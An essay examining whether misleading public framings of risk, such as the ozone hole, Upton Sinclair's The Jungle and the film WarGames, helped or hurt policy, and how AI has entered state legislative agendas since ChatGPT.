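# When misleading public framings of AI risk help or hurt policy

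## Framing, accuracy and sound policy

Governments began writing laws about artificial intelligence (AI) when most people, including lawmakers, knew the technology mainly from films, headlines and chatbots. Popular images of AI included robots that hunt people, chatbots that become conscious and a world without jobs. Each was partly wrong, and each drew politicians' attention. Earlier campaigners for clean food and a safe atmosphere also faced the question of whether a misleading picture can lead to good policy, and the outcomes of their campaigns are known.

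Scholars of politics and communication study such pictures as framings. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) traced the effect to selection and salience, meaning that a speaker picks some parts of a perceived reality and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest. A complete framing defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example is American news during the Cold War, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy. Many texts perform only one or two of these functions. The remedy matters most for policy, and it often arrives without argument, because an audience that has accepted the problem and its cause is already inclined towards a particular law.

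What a framing leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observed that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news coverage presented a choice between war now and sanctions now with war probably later. The coverage left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so few people considered it.

The political scientist Druckman (2001) pointed out in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* that researchers had been using "framing" for two different effects. Equivalence framing puts the same information in logically equivalent words, such as 5 per cent unemployment and 95 per cent employment. In the classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that will kill 600 people, and to choose between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance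 of saving nobody. The expected number saved is 200 either way (⅓ × 600), and 72 per cent took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies with a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. These are the same two programmes, but only 22 per cent of this group took the certain one.

Emphasis framing draws attention to one relevant consideration rather than another. A Ku Klux Klan rally can be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety, and government spending on the poor as helping people get ahead or as raising taxes. The rival statements differ in meaning, and they may all be true. Most framings of AI risk are of this kind, which makes manipulation harder to prove, because it is not irrational to change one's mind in response to a new consideration. Druckman concluded that citizens mostly use frames competently. Amsalem and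 Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects where people met competing frames.

### Four ways to mislead

A misleading framing leaves a typical audience with a false belief about what the risk is, how likely it is or when it will come. Its words may be literally true. Because the definition depends on what people end up believing, nobody can tell whether a framing is misleading from the text alone. Druckman separates frames in communication from frames in thought, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. A simplification that leaves no false belief about the risk is not misleading, even if specialists object to it.

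The crudest way to mislead is to say something false. In 2000, Spain's public polling institute, the CIS, found that 59 per cent of respondents agreed with the false statement "Climate change is a consequence of the hole in the ozone layer". A true statement with a false implication is harder to catch. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) put that year's peak at 10.5 million square miles. The rest of the headline said that long-term recovery remains on track, and NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributed the extra loss to the weather. If the headline had ended at "decade", it would still have been true, but many readers would have concluded that the effort to repair the ozone layer was failing.

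AI has unusually many loaded labels, terms that bring associations from another field, because so much of its technical vocabulary comes from human psychology. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. "Hallucination", for example, is the usual word for a false answer from a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. In psychology it means a perception without a stimulus, but a model that produces a false sentence need not have perceived anything. Mills and Angell, two critics the review discusses, object that the word suggests a system that knows the truth and has briefly lapsed. Attention then shifts from the product's design to its supposed state of mind. The proposed alternatives ("mirage", "confabulation", "bullshit") carry associations of their own. "Chain of thought", the name for the intermediate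 text that many models write before an answer, suggests a record of deliberation, though the text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer "intermediate computations".

Words such as "understands" do little harm among specialists. Rehak (2021) argues in *The Language Labyrinth* that the trouble comes when they spread to journalism and politics, where they lose their technical limits. An official who believes that a system "understands" cases will be more willing to let it decide on social benefits or assist in court, and companies will be glad to sell it for that purpose. This argument is plausible, but it infers what officials would probably do from the meaning of words. Anyone who wants to link a particular metaphor to a particular law needs separate evidence.

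Language that plays down what AI is can mislead lawmakers about its risks as badly as language that treats it as a person. Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" to warn against reading understanding into fluent text, but some people have taken it to mean that the models have no internal structure at all. Freire and colleagues challenge that reading by citing an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation.

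Fictional images can mislead readers without stating anything false. Rehak lists HAL 9000 and the Terminator among the common examples. A picture editor who puts a metal skull above an article about software leads readers to think the danger is a hostile robot, and the newspaper will never print a correction because it made no explicit claim.

### The ozone hole

If the ozone hole is a guide, the accuracy of a public framing matters less for policy than one might think. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and can cause cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the cheap and apparently harmless gases in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which other researchers had suggested would destroy ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported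 in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40 per cent below its level in the 1960s. The press soon called this the ozone hole, and NASA, the American space agency, made colour animations of it.

The encyclopedia entry *Ozone Hole* describes a seasonal thinning of the ozone layer, not a literal hole, and the edge in the pictures is a contour that scientists chose. NASA's *Ozonewatch 2016* draws it at 220 Dobson units, a measure of total ozone, because observers had found no lower values over Antarctica before 1979. The picture also misled people about where ozone was being lost, because the evidence in 1987 did not show a hole opening over places like Chicago. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, the former chief American negotiator Benedick (2005) recalled that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically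 meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. Most scientists thought the Antarctic hole was an anomaly, possibly with natural causes.

Yet the picture suggested the right remedy. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar asked why the public had grasped the ozone threat but not climate change. Part of his answer is that the ozone threat came with "bridging metaphors", comparisons that people already knew from popular culture. Vice magazine, retelling the argument, mentions the shield around a spaceship. The ozone threat also produced a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk in everyday life. If a shield has a hole in it, the obvious response is to find whatever is making the hole and stop it. In September 1987 dozens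 of nations signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFCs. About two weeks later, the first results of an Antarctic expedition showed high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. By March 1988 an international panel had implicated CFCs beyond dispute.

Remedy fit is how well the measure a framing suggests would reduce the actual harm. It is separate from accuracy, and the ozone picture scored poorly on accuracy but very well on fit. This was not just luck, because the case against CFCs was eleven years older than the picture, so the public's alarm was directed at a cause and a remedy that chemists had already worked out. A misleading picture is riskier when it appears before anyone has a sensible proposal.

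### *The Jungle*

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* helped bring about laws that did not address the problem he wanted to expose. Sinclair, a socialist, spent seven weeks among the meatpackers of Chicago and wrote about the misery of immigrant workers. When the book came out in February 1906, readers paid more attention to what went into the sausages. Sinclair complained that he had aimed at the public's heart and hit its stomach. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, whose report confirmed much of the filth, though not the novel's most famous horror, in which men fell into rendering vats and were made into lard. On 30 June 1906 Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act. Neither law improved the workers' wages or hours.

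Apart from its claim about lard, the novel's account of the plants was fairly accurate. The remedy addressed the harm to people who ate the meat but not the harm to the workers who packed it. One can therefore judge a remedy's fit only against a specific harm, and the audience may pick a different harm from the one the author had in mind. Entman allowed that the frame guiding a reader's conclusion may differ from both the frame in the text and the writer's intention.

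### What makes an outcome sound

A sound policy addresses a real harm, imposes a proportionate burden, uses workable definitions, can survive court challenges and can be revised. A law that fits the harm can still be bad if it fails to meet one of the other criteria.

The Montreal Protocol does well on all of them. The harm was real. The cost looked frightening, since CFCs and related chemicals supported billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs, but industry developed substitutes within a few years. The terms were workable because the treaty listed chemicals, and inspectors can check whether a factory makes them. More than 180 nations eventually ratified it. Its designers also expected to be wrong about details, so expert panels reassess the science at intervals, and governments have used their findings to extend the list from 8 chemicals to over 90.

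The Pure Food and Drug Act shows how a weak definition can limit a law. The act banned "misbranded" drugs, but in 1911 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a supposed cancer treatment, that the word covered false statements about a drug's contents and not false promises of a cure. Congress amended the act in 1912 and replaced it in 1938. Drafters who start from a phrase like "killer robot" or "sentient machine" face the same difficulty, because a judge will eventually have to decide what the phrase covers.

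### Compared with what?

A misleading framing helped if policy would have been worse without it, which nobody can observe. Druckman encountered the same difficulty with manipulation, because identifying it requires knowing what people would have preferred under other, often ill-defined circumstances. Whether a framing helped can also depend on whether the resulting policy is compared with what an accurate framing would have produced or with what would have happened without any campaign.

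For ozone, there is a good case that action would have come anyway. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and governments signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the *Nature* report. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth notes that few news stories on ozone appeared between 1977 and 1985, when much of the policy framework took shape, and concludes that action came without public pressure. Negotiators claimed to have deliberately ignored the Antarctic hole because no theory could yet explain it. But *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023), a historical article, points to the rapid spread of NASA's images from late 1985 and argues that they were prominent in the minds of many of the people involved, whatever the official line was. News coverage before 1985 can't settle what influenced the cuts agreed in 1987. The images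 came too late to affect the framework, but they may have done a good deal to strengthen those cuts.

*The Jungle* is best compared with the book Sinclair meant to write, one that would win support for the workers. If readers had demanded shorter hours for packers, the resulting law might have failed the test of durability, because the Supreme Court had struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in *Lochner v. New York* in 1905. Compared with that outcome, cleaner meat looks like a respectable result.

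Process tracing is the usual way to make some progress on such questions. The researcher takes a single case, writes down what each rival explanation implies about the record, and then checks the dated drafts, memos, votes and testimony. Some evidence is a minimum requirement, such as proof that the story came before the vote it is supposed to have caused. Other evidence would be hard to explain in any other way, such as a minister's note that gives the story as the reason for a change of position. In the 1906 case, the dates alone make it much more likely that the novel influenced the meat inspection law than the pure food law, though it probably helped the latter through the House in June. The Senate had passed the pure food bill in February, after years of campaigning by the government chemist Harvey Wiley and before the novel had had time to cause a stir. The meat inspection measure reached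 the Senate in May, in the middle of the uproar.

The reasons for President Reagan's support for the ozone treaty are less clear. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified records, released documents showing that the president's Council of Economic Advisers swayed the cabinet and that Reagan sent handwritten guidance for the talks. Former officials emphasize other factors. In TIME, George Shultz, then secretary of state, suggests that surgery and a love of the outdoors helped Reagan understand what the ozone hole meant, while Lee Thomas, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, mentions business support and a market for alternatives. Memories shared with a film-maker or a magazine decades later deserve less weight than a memo written the week of the decision.

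Careful tracing can't correct for a bad choice of cases. Suppose that 40 campaigns use misleading framings and 40 use accurate ones, and that four of each end in a law. Both kinds then succeed one time in ten. But misleading framings are often more memorable, so a historian who starts from famous successes might find all four of the misleading campaigns and only one of the accurate ones, and conclude that exaggeration works four times as well. Starting from famous successes also leaves out the campaigns that failed and the undramatic laws that passed without any public framing, so the historian needs to look for both.

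Ungar at least compared a success with a failure, but ozone and climate differ in far more than their metaphors. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, attributes the contrast to the difference between "tame" problems, which have an agreed definition and a findable solution, and "wicked" ones, which have neither. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, credits the success on ozone to clear stakes, accessible substitutes and a small number of parties. The point about substitutes is questionable, since according to *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, the chemical companies had made little progress towards precise replacements in the mid-1980s, and even the largest American ones opposed a binding treaty until the last months of negotiations. Still, a problem with few producers is easier to solve than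 one with billions of them, so the ozone treaty might have succeeded even with a much worse metaphor than a hole in a shield.

### Why accuracy needs a date

The claim that CFCs were destroying the ozone over Antarctica was still a hypothesis in September 1987 and became an established finding six months later. A campaigner who stated it as fact in 1987 was overclaiming, though the claim turned out to be true. The panel that reported in 1988 also found that the satellite instrument behind the famous images had been overestimating the depletion, but this came months too late to affect the negotiations.

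Claims about AI go out of date quickly, including those meant to correct exaggerations. In a 2021 critique of inflated language, Rehak wrote that artificial neural networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons. That was already too low for leading systems, since AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had about 650,000. Rehak also wrote that a network would never get bored with its training data or refuse to cooperate. In 2026, chatbots decline requests every day because their makers train them to. Rehak's sentence may well still be right about boredom and free choice, but as a forecast of what users would see, it was wrong within a couple of years.

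Judging a framing fairly therefore requires knowing the exact claim, when it was made and what evidence was available at the time. If a false framing later comes true, that affects whether the resulting law is still useful, but it does not make the original speaker accurate. For example, someone who believed a claim made in 2015 that a danger had already arrived was wrong about the timing, even if the danger did arrive in 2026.

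### From story to credibility

An inaccuracy in a story reaches a statute only indirectly. The story must first get the attention of people who already have too many problems to deal with. It may then change public opinion, or only the minds of a few officials. Somebody proposes a remedy, which may come from the story or, as with CFCs, may have been prepared earlier. When drafters turn the remedy into legal text, a vivid error either disappears or becomes a definition that courts must apply. The ozone "hole" disappeared at this stage because the Montreal Protocol regulated named chemicals. Years later, the public finds out whether the danger was as described and decides how far to believe the next warning.

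The same error can help at one of these steps and hurt at another. Overstated satellite readings probably made the ozone hole more alarming on television, and they did no visible harm to the scientists' standing, because the 1988 findings were bad enough without them. Campaigners whose predicted disaster doesn't happen have no such findings to protect their standing.

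## How vivid stories reach the political agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which people come to see some issues, and not others, as needing action. The main theories of it fit together fairly well because each explains a different part of how a story can lead to a law. Together they predict what a vivid story can and can't do, and the film *WarGames* (1983) is a good test of that prediction.

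### Getting noticed

During the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political news in the newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town. Across the main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, welfare and civil rights), the correlation between the amount of media coverage and the importance voters gave each issue was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

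McCombs and Shaw had pooled the voters' answers, so this figure compares a handful of issues rather than 100 people. Even with seven issues, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.71 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Theirs was well above that, but a correlation can't show whether the news influenced voters or the reverse. Editors may have been covering what their audience already cared about. In 1982 Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder complained in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* that the many similar studies had produced "considerable confusion". They ran experiments instead, showing people secretly edited newscasts over several days. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence rated defence as a more important problem than they had before, while a control group did not. This is much better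 evidence that the news was changing people's priorities.

This effect does not depend on the story being true. A false story about defence would presumably have moved the issue up the list just as much, provided viewers believed it.

Attention does not last, however. The economist Anthony Downs described its usual course in a 1972 essay, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. At first only some experts or interest groups worry about a problem, though conditions are often worse then than later. A dramatic event then brings "alarmed discovery" and great confidence that somebody can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage people realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem may come from arrangements they benefit from, as smog comes from cars they like to drive. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and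 the rest get bored. In the last stage the issue gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that the government set up when interest peaked usually survive.

Downs expected only some issues to go through this cycle. The likely ones hurt a minority of people, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Riots held the attention of American television audiences in the 1960s, and when the riots stopped, interest in their causes fell sharply. A vivid story can make a dull but serious problem exciting, but only for a while.

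There is some evidence that governments act on this timetable. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared peaks in public concern with peaks in the activity of government organisations. It found that government activity peaked at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards, which leaves little time to devise a new remedy.

Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that often set off such peaks, and called them focusing events. They are sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or potentially so), affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and to officials at almost the same time. The standard example is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing for about fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. A film doesn't meet Birkland's definition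 because it harms nobody, but it can shape how people interpret the next real incident.

### Worry that feeds on itself

Alarm about a risk sometimes keeps growing after the evidence has stopped growing, and news coverage and disasters don't fully explain why. In 1999 Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein offered an explanation they called the availability cascade. It builds on Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. When somebody voices a fear, those who hear it find the danger easier to imagine, and they repeat the fear to others. People with no information of their own reasonably take the number of worried neighbours as evidence, while those with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Each new voice then makes the fear look better supported than it is. Activists, journalists and politicians who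 understand this process, whom Kuran and Sunstein called availability entrepreneurs, can start a cascade on purpose.

Kuran and Sunstein's main case was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical company had buried about 20,000 tons of waste there by the early 1950s, and a school and houses later went up beside the site. In 1978, after local newspaper reports and a campaign by residents, the state declared a health emergency, and hundreds of families eventually left. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic waste sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein argued that people's fear far exceeded what the evidence supported, that studies had failed to confirm most of the feared illness, and that the billions of dollars spent on Superfund could have saved more lives elsewhere.

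Critics have several good replies. Follow-up research by New York's health department found more premature births than expected among babies born near Love Canal before the evacuation, though no overall excess of cancer. Cascades can also spread true beliefs as easily as false ones, as Kuran and Sunstein accepted, so calling a public alarm a cascade does not show that it was exaggerated. Showing that requires separate evidence about the size of the risk. Psychologists of risk such as Paul Slovic add that ordinary people care about more than the expected number of deaths. They mind whether a company imposed the danger on them without asking, and they are not obviously wrong to.

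Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect officials from sudden public pressure, for instance by having experts review proposed regulations. This might have prevented some wasteful policies, but it might also have left the residents of Love Canal living there, because officials had been slow to respond to their complaints until the story became news.

### Where remedies come from

The theories so far explain why lawmakers look at a problem. John Kingdon was more interested in how they choose a remedy. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and concluded that three largely separate streams run through government. In the first, officials notice problems through statistics, crises or complaints. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. They drop the ideas that look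 unworkable, too expensive or politically unacceptable, and recombine the rest. The third is politics, meaning elections, the national mood and changes of administration. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, but it soon closes. It most benefits people who have been promoting a proposal for years and waiting for a problem to attach it to.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy so often barely changes for a decade and then changes a great deal at once. Congress can't attend to every subject, so it leaves most of them to small groups of specialists, who make small adjustments. This lasts as long as outsiders accept the specialists' view of the issue. In the 1950s, American coverage of nuclear power was largely about cheap energy and progress. When coverage turned to accidents and waste, other committees, state governments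 and courts got involved. Regulation tightened, and orders for new reactors had already collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A change in the accepted view of an issue can have large effects because it brings in people who had not been paying attention.

Together, these theories predict that a vivid story will affect whether and when lawmakers act, but that what they do will depend mostly on proposals specialists already have. The ozone treaty fits this prediction, since chemists had identified CFCs as a threat long before anyone saw pictures of the hole. The prediction would be wrong if the laws that follow a story contained remedies nobody had thought of before it, or if they would have passed at the same time without it.

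### *WarGames* and the president's question

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. In the film, a teenager uses his home computer to dial phone numbers in search of other computers. He reaches one that belongs to the military and starts what he thinks is a game called global thermonuclear war. The military computer, which runs simulations of nuclear conflict, then tries to launch real missiles. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

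President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the night after it opened. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that he described the plot the following Wednesday to national security advisers and 16 members of Congress, at a meeting about arms talks with the Soviet Union. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey replied a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

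Vessey could answer so quickly because specialists had been worrying about this for sixteen years. In April 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, warned that once many users could reach a computer over a network, a skilled intruder could browse its files. Vessey passed the president's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham was a friend of Ware's. He also knew that the NSA was breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that those countries would one day be able to do the same to the United States.

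Ware had also helped with the film, which carried his warning to the top of the government after official channels had failed to. Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote the film, doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone, so they asked Ware. According to Kaplan, he told them that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open.

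### How accurate was it?

The film's depiction of how hackers got in was accurate for its time. Hackers did use automatic dialling to find computers, and teenagers and young adults did break into serious systems. That same summer, a Milwaukee group called the 414s (after their area code) broke into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. Even the confusion between a simulation and an attack had a precedent. In November 1979, a training exercise appeared on the live warning system at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and for a few minutes it looked like a Soviet missile strike.

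NORAD's computers could not launch missiles, so *WarGames* was wrong about the consequence that made it frightening. NORAD's job was to warn of an attack. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, the film's co-writer Lawrence Lasker recalls a conversation with General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD. Hartinger complained that the Pentagon kept pressing for faster decisions with fewer people involved, but said he slept well knowing that a human was still in command.

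*WarGames* also left viewers with a less obvious error, the idea that the main danger to computers was a clever outsider with a modem. In April 1984 the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials wrote in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* that media attention "consistently focuses" on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat remained people with authorised access. The film was therefore a misleading framing by the definition used here, even though much of its technical detail was sound.

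### The directive

On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes the directive's aim as a "comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's telecommunications and automated information systems. The directive warned that foreign intelligence services were already exploiting such systems extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could too.

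The directive left out the film's teenagers and missile computers. Latham, who drafted most of it, focused on foreign interception, which the NSA understood best, and put the NSA in charge of dealing with that threat. This remedy came from the agency's existing expertise, and perhaps its ambitions, and had almost nothing to do with the film's plot. The directive mainly offered private companies advice and encouragement, so Kaplan probably overstates the NSA's new authority in describing it as covering government, business and personal computers. Still, the authority alarmed people who remembered that Congress had set limits on domestic spying.

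Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to a secret presidential order that gave the NSA, a foreign intelligence agency, a role in domestic computing. Kaplan credits him with the law that overrode it. Latham and the NSA's director, William Odom, both testified on the bill in February 1987, according to *Computer Security Act*, an index to the proceedings. The text in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) gave the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, the job of writing security standards for sensitive but unclassified federal systems. The bureau would draw on the NSA's technical guidelines only as far as it judged them suitable. Every federal agency had to identify its sensitive systems within six months and write a security plan for them within a year. Everyone who used or managed those systems needed regular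 training.

Reagan signed the act in January 1988. It was a better policy than the directive because it kept the useful duty to take computer security seriously and corrected the part that threatened civil liberties. Its training and planning rules also did something about careless or dishonest insiders. MEL Magazine says that privacy concerns prevented the committee planned under NSDD-145 from ever forming, but that is doubtful, because documents in the committee's name survive from the following years.

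### The computer crime laws

Events in Congress were similar, but the film's effect there is harder to isolate because members were interested in computer crime well before 1983. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on another such bill, held on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before *WarGames* opened.

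The pace did pick up afterwards. The House Committee on Small Business' *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act, H.R. 3075* (1983) records that a House subcommittee took evidence on 14 July 1983 about a bill to protect small firms. In September and October, Representative Dan Glickman chaired three days of hearings on computer security. Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* recounts that they opened with a clip from the film. The clip showed the hero getting into his school's computer to change a grade, rather than the scene with the missiles. Glickman said that the sequence was reportedly "quite realistic in terms of what real hackers do", and he was right about that scene.

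Goodfellow (1983), a witness on the first day, blamed the 414s and the media "hoopla" about them for giving hacking a bad name, and tried to explain what most hackers did. GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983) summarises the government auditors' testimony on 17 October that federal agencies needed a comprehensive policy. A White House memo, *Testimony of Floyd Clarke on Computer Crime* (Fielding, 1983), cleared the FBI's evidence for the same day. The file around the memo shows that the FBI supported the pending bills even though it had no accurate statistics on computer crime. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Attacks on computers* counted six such bills in the House that year.

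In its 1984 report, the House committee responsible for the bill called the film a "realistic representation" of how a home computer could dial numbers automatically and get into other machines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. The committee was careful to endorse only this part of the film, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention a computer starting a war.

Congress passed the first federal computer crime law that October. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020) lists its three offences: gaining unauthorised access to obtain national security information, doing so to obtain financial information, and trespassing in a government computer and then using, changing, destroying or disclosing what was there. Critics soon called the law too narrow, and the Justice Department said it made prosecution difficult. Both chambers finished work on its replacement, the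 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in early October 1986, according to the Senate's report (an exhibit in *Oracle Corporation et al v. SAP AG et al*, 2010). The Act changed what prosecutors had to prove about intent and added offences such as damaging computers, trafficking in passwords and gaining access in order to defraud.

The drafters avoided the film's vocabulary, and Berris points out that the word "hacking" does not appear in the act. The act refers to access "without authorization" and to a "computer", which it defines so broadly that it excludes only devices such as automated typewriters and pocket calculators. This wording made the law durable, but also far wider than anyone in 1986 can have intended. Courts have applied it to anything with a processor, and a modern definition of a protected computer covers almost every internet-connected device, including fitness trackers. For years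 federal courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court dealt with part of this problem. A police sergeant had looked up a licence plate for money. The court held that people who are entitled to see information do not "exceed authorized access" merely by using it for a bad purpose. The ruling removed the danger of criminalising a good deal of ordinary behaviour, but it also means that the main federal computer crime law does little about many dishonest insiders, the group the House subcommittee had called the greatest threat in 1984.

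*WarGames* may have pushed the law slightly towards a focus on trespass. The bills of the 1970s were mainly about using computers for fraud and about damaging them, which employees could do as easily as strangers. By 1984 trespass had become the central concern. But the 1984 law also covered authorised users who used their access for unauthorised purposes, and Congress dropped this wording only in 1986, three years after the film came out. The desire to avoid criminalising employees who played games on an office computer explains this change better than the film does.

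### Documents and memories

Some parts of the often told story that Reagan saw a film and the United States got a computer crime law are much better supported than others. The screening is well documented. TWZ's *War Games the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously* (2019) points to the Reagan Library's list of films the president watched. The directive, the hearings, the laws and the earlier bills all left dated texts.

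The account of the White House conversation relies more on memory. Kaplan drew on interviews with participants and on documents from the Reagan Library, but does not specify in his article which details came from which. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan broke the silence after the film by asking, "Could that really happen?" Both Reagans may have asked, or the question may have been credited to the wrong person over the years. Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, which the president had formed long before, but agrees that this one stayed on Reagan's mind.

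For the link between the question and the directive, the best evidence would be a memo from June 1983 that ordered a study because the president had asked about a film. Kaplan may have seen one, but quotes none. The case is still fairly convincing, because the question came before the 414s became national news, and because nothing else obviously explains why a president would raise the matter in a meeting about arms control. A claim by David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, is much weaker. Lewis says that both superpowers took weapons systems offline after the film and put more people in the loop. This would be its greatest achievement by far, but it rests on one person's recollection. (A similar story, about President Biden and a *Mission: Impossible* film, needs the same scrutiny.)

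There is excellent written evidence that members of Congress had the film in mind, but weaker evidence that it changed the outcome. A politician may cite a film as the reason for a bill or just as an illustration that everyone will recognise. The bills already existed, and the 414s would probably have led to hearings without the film. The film may have brought the law forward by a year or two, but the United States would very likely have passed one in the 1980s anyway.

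The prediction mostly holds. The film affected when the president and probably Congress turned to the problem, while older proposals and institutions supplied nearly all of the policy content. The missiles, the film's largest inaccuracy, got the president's attention but appeared in no later text. The outsider was a smaller inaccuracy and harder to remove because it was closer to the truth.

### Attention to AI since ChatGPT

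OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. The 2025 edition, which used a revised method, reported a further rise of 21.3 per cent in 2024. Members of the US Congress proposed 88 bills related to AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023, but very few became law. American states passed more, having enacted one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to AI Index figures cited in *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026).

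Migineishvili and colleagues also collected reports from all 18 state committees on AI that had published one. Vermont's committee dates from 2018. The other 17 were created, or first took up AI, in 2023 or 2024. This looks very much like Downs's second stage, though the list leaves out committees that never published anything, and attention to AI had been rising before ChatGPT. The counts also can't separate the effect of a vivid story from the effect of ChatGPT itself, which millions of people were using.

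The most dramatic AI risks hardly appeared in these committees' reports. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the 18 reports with a database of risks compiled from 65 research documents. AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes was discussed in 48 per cent of the research documents but in none of the state reports. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57 per cent of the research documents and in only about one report in six. The committees were at least as likely as researchers to mention unequal performance between groups of people (50 per cent of reports against 17 per cent of research documents) and a lack of transparency (50 against 33). So a story familiar from films does not automatically reach the legislative agenda, even when legislators are paying close attention to AI.

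The committees' recommendations were mostly vague. Many called for AI literacy, risk assessments and human oversight, often without defining the terms. Connecticut's committee proposed a permanent advisory committee, Georgia's wanted the state to keep monitoring the law, and Vermont's advised against any new AI regulations for now. This is consistent with Kingdon's account. When an issue gets attention before anyone has a detailed proposal, people can most easily agree to study it further.

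The committees used different analogies for AI. Some compared it to the internet and others to the industrial revolution. The Illinois committee compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and the Massachusetts committee compared it to the space race. Migineishvili and colleagues argue that these metaphors suggest different policies. If AI is like the internet, regulation should focus on open standards, consumer rights and data protection. If it is like the space race, the state should fund research and consider national security. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test whether states with different metaphors later passed different laws. The *WarGames* case gives some reason for doubt, because the officials who drafted the policy kept very little of the story that had prompted them.

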